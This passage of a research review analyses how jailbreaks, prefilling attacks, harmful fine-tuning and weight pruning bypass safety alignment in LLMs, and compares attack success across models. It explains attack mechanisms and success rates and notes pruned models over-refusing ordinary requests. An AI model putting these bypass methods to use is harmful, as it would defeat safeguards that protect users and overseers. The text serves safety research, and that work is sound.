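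Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the large updates to agreeable openings also disrupt refusal openings, and later work is consistent with this. In *DataShield* (2026), the harmless examples that weakened safety most also changed the model's predictions on harmful requests most, especially on the opening tokens. Examples that barely weakened safety hardly changed those predictions.

The concentration on early tokens is therefore not specific to attacks. Any fine-tuning data with unexpected openings should cause it, so early gradients alone can't show that the change to the opening makes a model harmful. Better evidence is that Qi and colleagues prevented most of the damage by penalising changes to the first five tokens during training.

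Even so, fine-tuning seems to change more than the opening. If it changed only the first words, it shouldn't do much better than prefilling 40 tokens of a harmful answer. On the same 330 instructions, six steps of fine-tuning succeeded 87.9% of the time, while prefilling levelled off at 57.0%. The comparison is imperfect, because the prefilled words came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and may not have matched how Llama usually answers. But Leong and colleagues found that a forced 50-token refusal stopped only about half of the unsafe answers, which also suggests that fine-tuning changes more than the opening.

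In a narrower control, *GradShield* (2026) kept the first word of the harmful training answers the same as in a typical refusal. Fine-tuning still weakened a direction associated with safety and strengthened one associated with agreement. The change therefore went beyond the first token's probability, although it could still have been limited to the first few tokens. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that existing fine-tuning attacks mostly act on the first several tokens, but that some can do their damage after them.

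Fine-tuning also returns some models to the base model's behavior more completely than others. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Qwen models fine-tuned on insecure code gave the words of a harmful answer about the same probability as the base model did. The aligned model suppressed those words, and more strongly as the answer became more unethical, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment protects only the start of a response. In *SafeCOMM* (2025), however, models fine-tuned on telecommunications data still differed from the base model on the first tokens and approached it later, so they may begin to refuse and then comply.

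### Why later tokens stay close to the base model

Safety training usually includes complete refusals, but it changes the later tokens little, partly because the examples almost never start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write such answers. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely generates a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what follows one. The data may add to the problem, since the difference between preferred and rejected answers often lies mainly in their early tokens, according to *Shallow Preference Signals* by Qi, Qiu and colleagues.

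Bach and colleagues call the result "incomplete learning". They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction, while the training signal weakens along the answer. To find where training is incomplete, they look for "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model considers more likely than the aligned model does. If a(v) and b(v) are the aligned and base models' scores for such a token, they replace its score with

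a(v) − α[b(v) − a(v)],

where α sets the strength of the penalty. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success of a four-token prefilling attack from 47.5% to 0.2% without much effect on general abilities.

The formula only enlarges existing differences between the two models. If safety training had left the later tokens unchanged, b(v) − a(v) would be zero there and the penalty would have no effect. The experiment therefore suggests that some protection extends beyond the prefilled words but is too weak to change the outcome. It doesn't show how far into the answer the protection extends, because the penalty applies from the first generated token and could succeed by triggering a refusal immediately.

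The evidence that incomplete learning is the cause is weaker. Base-favoured tokens were most common at the start of the answer (about 45, compared with 35 later), where learning should be most complete. Bach and colleagues attribute this to competition between the old and new preferences during training, but it means the count isn't a straightforward measure of incomplete learning. They also compared the Llama-3.1 base model with the Llama-3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change in version.

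Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a more direct explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, which again depends on the gradient of size 1 − p. A base model can already continue a refusal once one has begun, so the later words of a refusal have high probabilities before safety training starts, and the model learns little from them. If "cannot" has a probability of 0.01 at the start of the answer and a word near the end has 0.95, the gradients are 0.99 and 0.05.

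They tested this on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off, for both refusals and harmful answers. Their proof assumes that this probability approaches 1, but they describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At 0.5 the gradient is still half its maximum size, so this mechanism would weaken learning on later tokens without stopping it.

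The same tendency to continue the current text makes an answer vulnerable after its start as well. Lyu and colleagues found that a short stretch of harmful text could redirect an answer even after many tokens of refusal. On this account, the position of the harmful text matters less than whether the model can stop continuing it.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion for training that penalises the expected harm of a model's own answers. Let H_t be the expected harmfulness of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. The contribution of position t to the gradient is

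G_t = E[Cov(H_t, ∇ log P(y_t | earlier tokens))],

where y_t is the token at that position and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The covariance measures whether choosing one token instead of another changes the expected harm. Suppose an answer has begun "I cannot help with that" and every possible next token leaves the expected harm at 0.01. The covariance is zero, and this position adds nothing to the gradient.

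Young calls the point after which nothing more affects harm the "harm horizon", and proves that every later position contributes zero. Later predictions can still change, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so an update made for the first token can affect the hundredth. The argument concerns where the output changes, and Young notes that it doesn't cover methods that act on internal activations, such as removing the refusal direction.

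Other training methods can produce a different pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and on harmful requests their divergence from the base model stays high throughout the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but it trains the model to assess the conversation before deciding, and most of the resulting change appears around the decision instead of on the first token. In models like these, the opening words may no longer be a weak point that so many attacks exploit.

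### The same first words from different internal changes

A model's choice of first word depends on many components, and different changes to them can add up to the same result. For example, suppose the only possible first words are "I" and "Sure", and the score of "I" minus the score of "Sure" equals a refusal signal minus an agreement signal. Either weakening the refusal signal or strengthening the agreement signal could then switch the model's choice from "I" to "Sure".

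| Case | Refusal signal | Agreement signal | Difference in scores | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain request | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2% |
| Attack that suppresses refusal | 1 | 2 | −1 | 73% |
| Attack that strengthens agreement | 6 | 7 | −1 | 73% |

Both attacks produce the same first-word probabilities, and therefore the same KL divergence from the original model. Measuring the refusal signal would distinguish the attacks, but measuring first-word probabilities cannot, because either a changed prompt or changed weights could produce them.

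The earlier results on Llama-2-7B-Chat suggest that this happens in practice. Harmful fine-tuning and DeepInception weakened refusal signals that identity-shifting fine-tuning and GCG mostly left in place. Prefilling belongs in the table's first row because it skips the model's choice of first word without changing that choice.

Shallow alignment is therefore good evidence that these attacks share a weak point in the output, if we describe it coarsely as control over the opening words. It also explains why attacks as different as a suffix and six training steps can work with so little effort. But the token-level results don't show that the attacks disable the same internal feature, and they are even weaker evidence that the attacks work by the same mechanism.

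### A safety signal deep inside a harmful answer

If prefilling only bypasses the model's decision to refuse, the model should still be able to refuse, even late in a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by inserting the assistant header again partway through the answer. The header is the short run of formatting tokens that marks the start of a model's turn, and chat models normally refuse right after it.

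With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, Gemma-2-9B refused to continue only 0.4% of the time on AdvBench. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the header, it refused 90.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate also returned to above 95% after 500 tokens. Inserting the header doesn't change the weights, so these results show directly that prefilling leaves the refusal mechanism usable. They also support shallow alignment, but add that the protection is tied to the start of a turn and that an experimenter can trigger it again later.

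Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. The probes were more than 99.5% accurate on validation data at the inserted header, and they kept working up to 2,500 tokens into a harmful answer. They did much worse at the last token of the answer, without the header. A signal that probes can read doesn't always lead to a refusal. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the probe detected nearly all harmful answers, but inserting the header was less effective at making the model refuse.

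The signal also persists under other attacks. On Gemma-2-9B, four prompt attacks, including GCG and PAIR, had an average success rate above 50%. Checking the probe every 25 tokens and stopping flagged answers reduced this rate to 2%. After harmful fine-tuning, the probe still caught about 90% of prefilled harmful answers on Gemma-2 and nearly all of them on Llama-2. Zhang and colleagues count these detections as refusals, even though the probe triggers the stop and the fine-tuned model itself may not refuse.

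The same signal survives all of the attacks, but this does not show that they work alike. The harmful text is already part of the input when the probe runs, and Lee and colleagues' probes of base models suggest that a model can recognise such content without any safety training. A shared mechanism would have to lie in what the attacks disable, and the signal shows only what they leave intact.

Inserting the header is more useful for that comparison, because the model has to turn the signal into a refusal itself. Fine-tuning weakened this method more than it weakened the probe. Fine-tuning may therefore damage the link between recognising harm and refusing, which prefilling leaves intact. To test this, researchers could repeat Lee and colleagues' patching experiment partway through a harmful answer, copying the original model's activations at the inserted header into the fine-tuned model.

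## Removing weights to find what the attacks have in common

Researchers can also compare attacks by pruning a model, which means setting chosen weights to zero, and seeing which attacks still work. If a behaviour disappears when a few weights are removed, it depended on them, so pruning gives causal evidence that a probe can't. Early pruning work looked for the weights a model needs to refuse. Later work looked for the weights it needs to write a harmful answer once it has stopped refusing, and many attacks depend on these weights.

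### Weights that support refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing but not for much else. They scored each weight's importance for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that scored high only for refusing. Removing less than 3% of the weights in the 7B model raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, down from 58%. When they removed the top-scoring refusal weights without sparing those needed for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35%.

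Removing less than 1% of the weights was enough to disable refusal when combined with an adversarial suffix or with sampling several answers. A small weight edit can therefore make a prompt attack easier.

Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so gibberish would count. This may matter, because *Imprint Reader* (2026) applied two of their scoring methods to Qwen3-14B and got a lot of garbled text. Still, other work supports the idea that safety depends on a few parts of the model. For example, researchers at NC State proposed that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and that a few essential components are enough for this.

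If so few weights support refusal, protecting them might stop fine-tuning attacks. Wei and colleagues tried this by freezing the most safety-relevant weights while fine-tuning the 7B model on ordinary instructions. After training on 50 examples, the attack success rate was 91% with nothing frozen and 85% with 67% of the weights frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only with ten examples, where it cut the rate from 53% to 23%.

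Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. But the frozen weights may instead have stopped working because changes to the trainable weights before them changed the inputs they received. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Ponkshe and colleagues questioned whether the weights contain a separable safety region at all. They took the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning and from mathematics training, and kept only the parts along the main directions of the original alignment update. This preserved more of the harmful effect than keeping the same number of random directions, but it usually preserved more of the mathematical improvement too. On Llama-2 7B with half the directions kept, harmfulness was 2.61 on a five-point scale, compared with about 2.1 for random directions, and mathematics accuracy was 26%,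 compared with 25%. They conclude that changes along these directions have the largest effect on behaviour of any kind. On this model, though, the advantage over random directions was clearer for harmfulness than for mathematics.

These results are compatible with the existence of a refusal direction. Ponkshe and colleagues point out that a direction can control refusal in one version of a model without belonging to a stable region that handles only safety. Pruning could still find small sets of important weights, because it scores each weight by its estimated effect on the output.

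### Finding the weights that produce harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, looked for the opposite kind of weight, one that helps a model write a harmful answer. They removed a model's refusals, collected its answers to 412 harmful requests, and computed the usual training loss on them, L = −log p(answer | request). They then gave each weight W the score

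I = W · ∂L/∂W.

Setting W to zero changes the loss by approximately −I, so deleting a weight with a negative score makes the harmful answer less likely. Wei and colleagues had used the absolute value of this score, which does not distinguish weights that help produce an answer from weights that suppress it.

The new method also needs a list of weights to spare. Orgad and colleagues scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions, this time using absolute values, and excluded those that mattered most. Here is how the selection works for three weights with invented numbers:

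| Weight | W | ∂L/∂W on harmful answers | I | Importance for ordinary tasks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 | 0.01 | Remove |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | Keep, because it suppresses harmful answers |
| C | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.12 | 0.15 | Keep, because ordinary tasks need it |

They removed about 0.0005% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 of the 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B. They also pruned the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. The models mostly kept their general abilities, with accuracy on trivia questions falling from 68% to 64% on Llama and from 69% to 65% on Qwen2.5-14B.

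Two controls suggest that the choice of weights matters. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had essentially no effect on harmfulness, and removing the next-highest-scoring weights had a smaller effect than removing the top ones. When Orgad and colleagues tried to prune factual knowledge in the same way, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to the loss of knowledge, so the method can't cleanly separate every ability from the rest.

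### Which attacks still work

Orgad and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a classifier that measures both whether the model complies and whether it gives specific, relevant information. Gibberish therefore scores low even though it contains no refusal.

They first tested prefilling, then combined it with "refusal ablation", which in their paper means pruning the weights that support refusal. This is a weight attack, but it differs from abliteration, which deletes the refusal direction. The table shows the largest reductions they achieved while trivia accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points.

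| Model | Prefilling: score before pruning | Reduction | Prefilling and refusal ablation: score before pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 92% | 0.79 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 96% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.21 | 94% | 0.66 | 91% |

These figures are optimistic because they are the best results from many pruning settings on a validation set. On a separate set of requests, with the settings fixed in advance, the combined attack scored 0.35 on the pruned Llama, compared with 0.67 on the original. It scored 0.13 on the pruned 14B Qwen and 0.46 on the pruned 32B Qwen. Pruning left a good deal of harmful ability in Llama and the 32B Qwen.

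Pruning also weakened a wide range of other attacks. Each cell below gives the harmfulness score before and after pruning.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 0.281 → 0.002 | Ineffective before pruning | Ineffective before pruning |
| Translated request with a role-play prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Request encoded in Base64 | Model cannot decode it | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
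| 256 examples of harmful exchanges in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

The suffix and role-play attacks almost stopped working after pruning, but pruning also made the models refuse more. Under prefilling, for example, Llama's refusal rate rose from 35% to 59%. The failure of these attacks therefore doesn't prove that the models had lost the ability to write harmful answers. The combined attack is a better test because it removes the weights that support refusal.

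After supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-3-7B, pruning reduced harmfulness under prefilling by 82%, but by only 39% when refusal was also ablated, so much of the apparent effect came from stronger refusals. After the next training stage, direct preference optimisation, pruning reduced harmfulness by 94% even with refusal ablated (allowing a loss of up to ten points of trivia accuracy). Preference training may therefore concentrate the ability to write harmful answers in fewer weights, although Orgad and colleagues say that testing this would require a more controlled experiment.

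The stronger refusals also affected harmless requests. The pruned Llama refused 70% of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The 14B Qwen apologised in 73% of its answers but usually went on to help. A prompt attack could therefore fail on a pruned model partly because the model had become more cautious in general.

Llama's result with 256 examples is the main exception among the prompt attacks. With 16 examples, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original, at 0.245 compared with 0.218. The model may depend less on the removed weights when the prompt contains a long series of harmful answers to imitate, but Orgad and colleagues did not test this.

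### One set of weights for many kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to prune using one category of harmful request, such as malware, and then tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech. They excluded examples that belonged to both, like malware that steals personal data. Pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others, which suggests that the removed weights don't only contain separate instructions for each topic. The weights selected for different categories also overlapped much more with one another than with those selected for trivia questions.

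This common set does not cover all harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated, harmless questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. Removing the weights selected using answers to harmful requests reduced this effect only occasionally. Orgad and colleagues reduced it reliably only when they selected weights using the bad advice itself.

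How well harmful answers can be separated from other abilities also depends on the model. The separation was absent in a 1.5B Qwen model, came with a loss of other abilities in a 7B one, and was clearest at 14B and 32B. The trend may continue in larger models, but the experiments covered only open models of up to 32B.

### Refusing, producing and recognising harm

Orgad and colleagues next removed either the weights that help produce harmful answers or those that support refusal, such as weight B in the earlier example.

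| Model | Weights removed | Harmfulness of answers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.55 (prefilled) | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful-answer weights | 0.04 (prefilled) | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal weights | 0.73 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 0.17 (prefilled) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmful-answer weights | 0.00 (prefilled) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Refusal weights | 0.78 | 4% |

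A model can lose the ability to refuse while keeping the ability to write a harmful answer, and vice versa. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different mechanisms. Here it shows that the model needs different weights for the two abilities.

The models could still recognise harm after losing the ability to write harmful answers. When given a short neutral opening, the pruned Llama labelled essentially all harmful requests as harmful, and the pruned 14B Qwen labelled 90% of them as harmful. Their explanations of the harm scored 4.2 and 3.9 out of 5, down from 4.6 and 5.0 before pruning. But Llama also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. Without the opening, both models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful.

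Recognition also survived harmful reinforcement learning in Kabir and Tiganj's experiments, but there the models kept producing harmful answers. We can therefore infer little from preserved recognition about which of the other two abilities an attack has changed.

Refusal is also easier to locate than the harmful-answer weights, which were much more spread out. Orgad and colleagues could remove refusal by pruning weights in five to seven consecutive layers, chosen by a search (layers 11 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B). For the harmful-answer weights, a comparable reduction required pruning across 16 of Llama's 32 layers, and on the Qwen models no block covering half the layers was enough.

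The location in Llama fits the repair experiments by Lee, Lee and colleagues on the same model. After harmful fine-tuning, restoring the original activations worked at layer 15 but not at layer 12. Pruning and harmful fine-tuning may therefore disrupt refusal in about the same place, though not necessarily through the same weights.

Two pruning methods may remove refusal through largely different weights, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Orgad and colleagues compared their own refusal weights with those chosen by Wei and colleagues' method, which removes about 2,600 times as many. The two edits had similar effects on behaviour, and the reported overlap was 0.02%. If this is the number of shared weights divided by the number in at least one of the sets, as in Orgad and colleagues' other comparisons, the difference in size means it could not exceed about 0.04%. An overlap of 0.02% would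 then mean that the larger set contained about half of the smaller one.

### The refusal gate and what lies behind it

Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of the machinery that writes harmful answers. Suffixes, prefilling and refusal ablation may bypass refusal in different ways, but the model still has to write the answer, and all three attacks work less well when the weights it uses to write harmful answers are removed.

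The attacks disable refusal but leave intact the weights that produce harmful answers, and all of them rely on those weights. They could do so even if each disabled refusal in a different way. The pruning results therefore explain why different attacks lead to similar answers, but they don't show whether the attacks change the same refusal features.

Pruning also shows only that the selected weights are necessary for much of the harmful output, not that they are sufficient. Writing malware, for example, also requires general abilities such as grammar and programming, which Orgad and colleagues deliberately protected. The knowledge behind the harmful answers may also survive pruning. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) reports multi-turn tests suggesting that its own edit may similarly bypass the harmful capability instead of removing it.

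Orgad and colleagues tested what pruning leaves behind by fine-tuning the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples. This partly restored the models' ability to write harmful answers, but the answers were often less useful than they looked. When asked to design a tool for generating fake business reviews, the original Llama, fine-tuned in the same way and prefilled, described the tool's features in detail, while the pruned one gave little more than a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT still scored the original model's answer at 0.95 and the pruned model's at 0.81. When a separate judge rated how much the answers would help a malicious user, the pruned models received more low ratings than the original models given the same fine-tuning.

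So fine-tuning can rebuild mechanisms that a model is missing, while an ordinary prompt attack, such as a suffix, can only use the ones it already has. But in an unpruned model those mechanisms are intact, and fine-tuning that stops refusals with only ten examples probably uses them rather than building new ones.

The recovery could come from repairing the pruned weights or from changing other weights to compensate. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, suggests a way to tell which happened. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of a model's performance on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. Applying the original unlearning update again still lowered performance, even after the model had trained on the material it was supposed to forget. The relearned knowledge therefore seems to have remained sensitive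 to the same weight changes.

The equivalent experiment here would set the pruned weights back to zero after harmful fine-tuning. If the harmful answers disappeared again, training had probably restored the original mechanism, and if they remained, it had created a new one. Researchers could also fine-tune an intact model on harmful examples and then remove the weights identified before fine-tuning, which would show whether an ordinary fine-tuning attack depends on the same mechanism as a suffix or a prefilled answer.

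## Attack success compared across many models

If an adversarial suffix and fine-tuning disable the same part of a model, models where that part is harder to disable should resist both. Researchers can test this without looking inside the models by running many attacks on many models and checking whether the same models resist each time. In the largest comparison of this kind, models that were vulnerable to one prompt attack were usually vulnerable to the others, but vulnerability to some kinds of fine-tuning followed a different pattern. However, that comparison tested whether attacks could recover forgotten knowledge, and there is much less data on refusal.

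### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one released by another group, for a total of 65. On a multiple-choice test, the original model scored 70%, while the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

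They then measured how much each of 11 attacks raised the score. Five were prompt attacks. GCG and AutoPrompt use the model's gradients to search for a string, BEAST and a modified PAIR work without gradients, and the fifth was a prompt written by hand. Each of the five used one fixed text for all the questions, so this PAIR did not rewrite individual requests as it does in the studies above. None used a persona or prefilled an answer.

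Che and colleagues call the other six "tampering attacks". Two of them temporarily change the model's internal vectors and leave its weights alone. The remaining four change the weights: pruning, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers, and fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA.

The result is a table with 65 rows and 11 columns. To summarise it, they used principal components, which are weighted combinations of the 11 scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. If three components are enough, the score of model i under attack j is roughly

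score ≈ m_j + a_i u_j + b_i v_j + c_i w_j,

where m_j is the attack's average score and u_j, v_j and w_j are its weights in the three components. Three numbers (a, b and c) then describe a model's vulnerability almost as well as all 11 scores.

Three components explained 89% of the variation. The largest separated the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers from the other nine. Che and colleagues also grouped the attacks by how closely their scores rose and fell together. Attacks with similar algorithms were mostly grouped together, but pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text were closest to the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. The two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers were less similar to each other than the prompt attacks were to the attacks on internal vectors.

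The attacks did not divide neatly into those that change the prompt and those that change the weights. This fits Leong and colleagues' finding that two kinds of fine-tuning can affect refusal differently.

### How closely tampering and prompt attacks agree

Across the 65 models, the prompt attacks' scores correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. The tampering attacks' correlations were more varied and generally weaker, both with the prompt attacks and with one another. Still, pruning, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text and the two attacks on internal vectors tended to work better on models where prompt attacks also did. This relationship was weaker for a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, although pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning still correlated with it.

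In the best version from each of eight unlearning methods, the gains from prompt attacks and tampering attacks seem only loosely related. The most effective prompt attack raised accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the method, and the most effective tampering attack raised it by 8 to 47. The correlation between the two is only about 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few methods.

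In the main text, Che and colleagues take the small number of components as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. In an appendix, however, they take the weaker correlations as a sign that tampering attacks work through different mechanisms from prompt attacks. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the paper, Casper (2025) put the first interpretation more cautiously, saying that the attacks don't seem to be doing completely different things.

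The two interpretations are compatible if the mechanisms overlap only partly, which a prediction test also suggests. Che and colleagues used the results of three attacks to predict the success of the strongest prompt attack on a model. Allowing tampering attacks among the three raised the R² of the best prediction from 0.77 to 0.82, so tampering provides some information that the other prompt attacks don't. Allowing them did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of prompt attacks.

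The scores might rise and fall together for a simpler reason. If an early version of a model has forgotten little, any attack has little to recover. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an early version still answers 65% of the questions correctly and a later one answers 25%. If no attack can push accuracy much above the original 70%, attacks can add about 5 points to the first and about 45 to the second. Every attack will then tend to score higher on the later version, whatever its mechanism. Che and colleagues gave more weight to the models that had unlearned most successfully, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The 65 models are also not independent, since nearly all come from eight training runs.

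Fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, so it is useful for estimating the worst that a prompt attack could do. But the comparison only measures the attacks' strength, and a stronger attack can beat a weaker one on every model even if the two work in completely different ways.

### The same comparison for refusal

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this time measuring compliance with harmful requests. Eight of the models had been trained to refuse such requests, and the ninth's developer had trained it to comply with everything.

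| | Unlearning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 65 | 9 |
| What the attacks recover | Knowledge of hazardous biology | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Variation explained by three components | 89% | 96% |
| Correlation between tampering and prompt attacks | Positive for most tampering attacks | No clear correlation |
| Models on which fine-tuning at least matched the best prompt attack | 64 | 8 |

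The refusal results matter most here, and they don't show the link that appeared in the unlearning experiments. But nine models are too few to rule that link out. If nine independent models gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.87, which includes both no relationship and a very strong one.

Nine models can differ along at most eight components, which also makes the 96% figure less impressive. All 11 attacks had positive weights in the first component, so some models were more vulnerable in general. The model trained to comply may account for part of this pattern, since no attack could raise its compliance by much.

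On the same nine models, however, the success of tampering attacks correlated well with that of Cascade, a private attack by the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. Cascade was also among the most effective attacks. If the weaker prompt attacks failed on most of the models, their scores would have varied too little to show a correlation. But with so many pairs of attacks and so few models, one or two strong correlations could arise by chance.

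Even tests on more models might give different answers for refusal training and unlearning. Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge usable, while unlearning tries to make it unusable. Orgad and colleagues found that refusing and producing harmful content depend on largely different weights, so attacks that restore lost knowledge in the same way might still disable refusal in different ways.

Attack results are also harder to interpret for unlearning than for refusal. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that the attacks often add information to the model, which makes it hard to tell whether they have recovered old knowledge or taught something new. It also criticises multiple-choice accuracy as a measure. In Che and colleagues' experiments, however, a single training step on harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage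 points for six of the eight methods. That is very little training in which to learn a subject, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

Prompts often can't reach knowledge hidden by unlearning. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found that the unlearning method RMU resisted prompt attacks well. Che and colleagues, however, recovered most of an RMU model's lost accuracy by tampering with it.

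### Prompts that make fine-tuning stronger

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared prompts rather than models in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. They measured how harmful a model's answers were when an attacker used a jailbreak prompt alone and when the attacker combined the same prompt with fine-tuning. Prompts that worked better alone also tended to produce stronger combined attacks. This correlation remained when the researchers excluded prompts that had no effect alone.

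Murphy and colleagues think this correlation may reveal an important connection between the two kinds of vulnerability, but they caution that they had few data points, especially for prompts that worked well alone. The correlation would make sense if prompts and fine-tuning weakened the same refusal signal, since their effects would add up. But it could also appear if fine-tuning strengthened a separate push towards compliance, because both measurements use the same prompt. A prompt that weakens the refusal signal would still do so after fine-tuning, so stronger prompts would still give stronger attacks.

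### Jailbreaks that work on several models

Prompt attacks found on one model often work on another, which suggests that the weaknesses they exploit are not specific to one company's safety training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters to see how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another.

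They compared the models' representations using 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then measured the overlap between the two models' lists as the fraction of distinct entries that appeared in both. For example, two lists of three entries that share two have four distinct entries between them, so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

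Pairs of models with very similar representations never showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues then changed the similarity directly by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. In the largest of three such experiments, the overlap between a Qwen model and a Gemma model rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it imitated, even though the imitating model had not been trained on the other's answers to harmful requests. The experiments covered only three pairs of models, but they are better evidence than a correlation alone. They suggest that jailbreaks exploit the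 way models represent text in general, as well as gaps in their safety training.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this back to pretraining. The researchers gave 75 one-billion-parameter base models the same safety training. They trained each one twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, then correlated these rates between models.

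| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models from the same base model failed on almost exactly the same prompts. Repeating pretraining on the same data, with a different random starting point and data order, changed which prompts worked nearly as much as pretraining on different data did. When Chang and colleagues used other safety data on three of the base models, the gap between the first two rows was almost unchanged.

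Two models could have the same overall attack success rate but fail on different prompts. The choice of pretraining data accounted for about half of the variation in success rate but had little effect on which prompts succeeded.

These findings fit Jain and colleagues' account that prompt attacks work by altering the activations that reach the weight changes from safety training. Those activations depend largely on pretraining, so the gaps in safety training should too. But neither transfer study included attacks on the weights. Fine-tuning starts from the same representations, but it can change them or how the model uses them.

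### Shared targets and general robustness

Two attacks that share a target should have correlated success rates across models, but their success rates can also correlate without a shared target. In an invented example, safety training builds two separate components, A and B. An adversarial suffix disables only A, fine-tuning disables only B, and developers give three models different amounts of safety training.

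| Safety training | Strength of A | Strength of B | Suffix succeeds | Fine-tuning succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 2 | 80% | 90% |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 50% | 60% |
| Heavy | 6 | 6 | 20% | 30% |

The two attacks' success rates are perfectly correlated across models, and a single principal component explains all the variation, even though the attacks have no component in common. This is because the models differ only in how robust they are overall.

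Chang and colleagues show how to remove some of these general differences. Many of their prompts combined one of 91 jailbreak templates with one of 300 harmful requests. For each model, they estimated how effective each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. The remaining variation was specific to particular combinations of template and request. It distinguished models with the same base model from those with separate pretraining runs much more sharply, with the gap between the two groups' correlations growing from 0.210 to 0.525.

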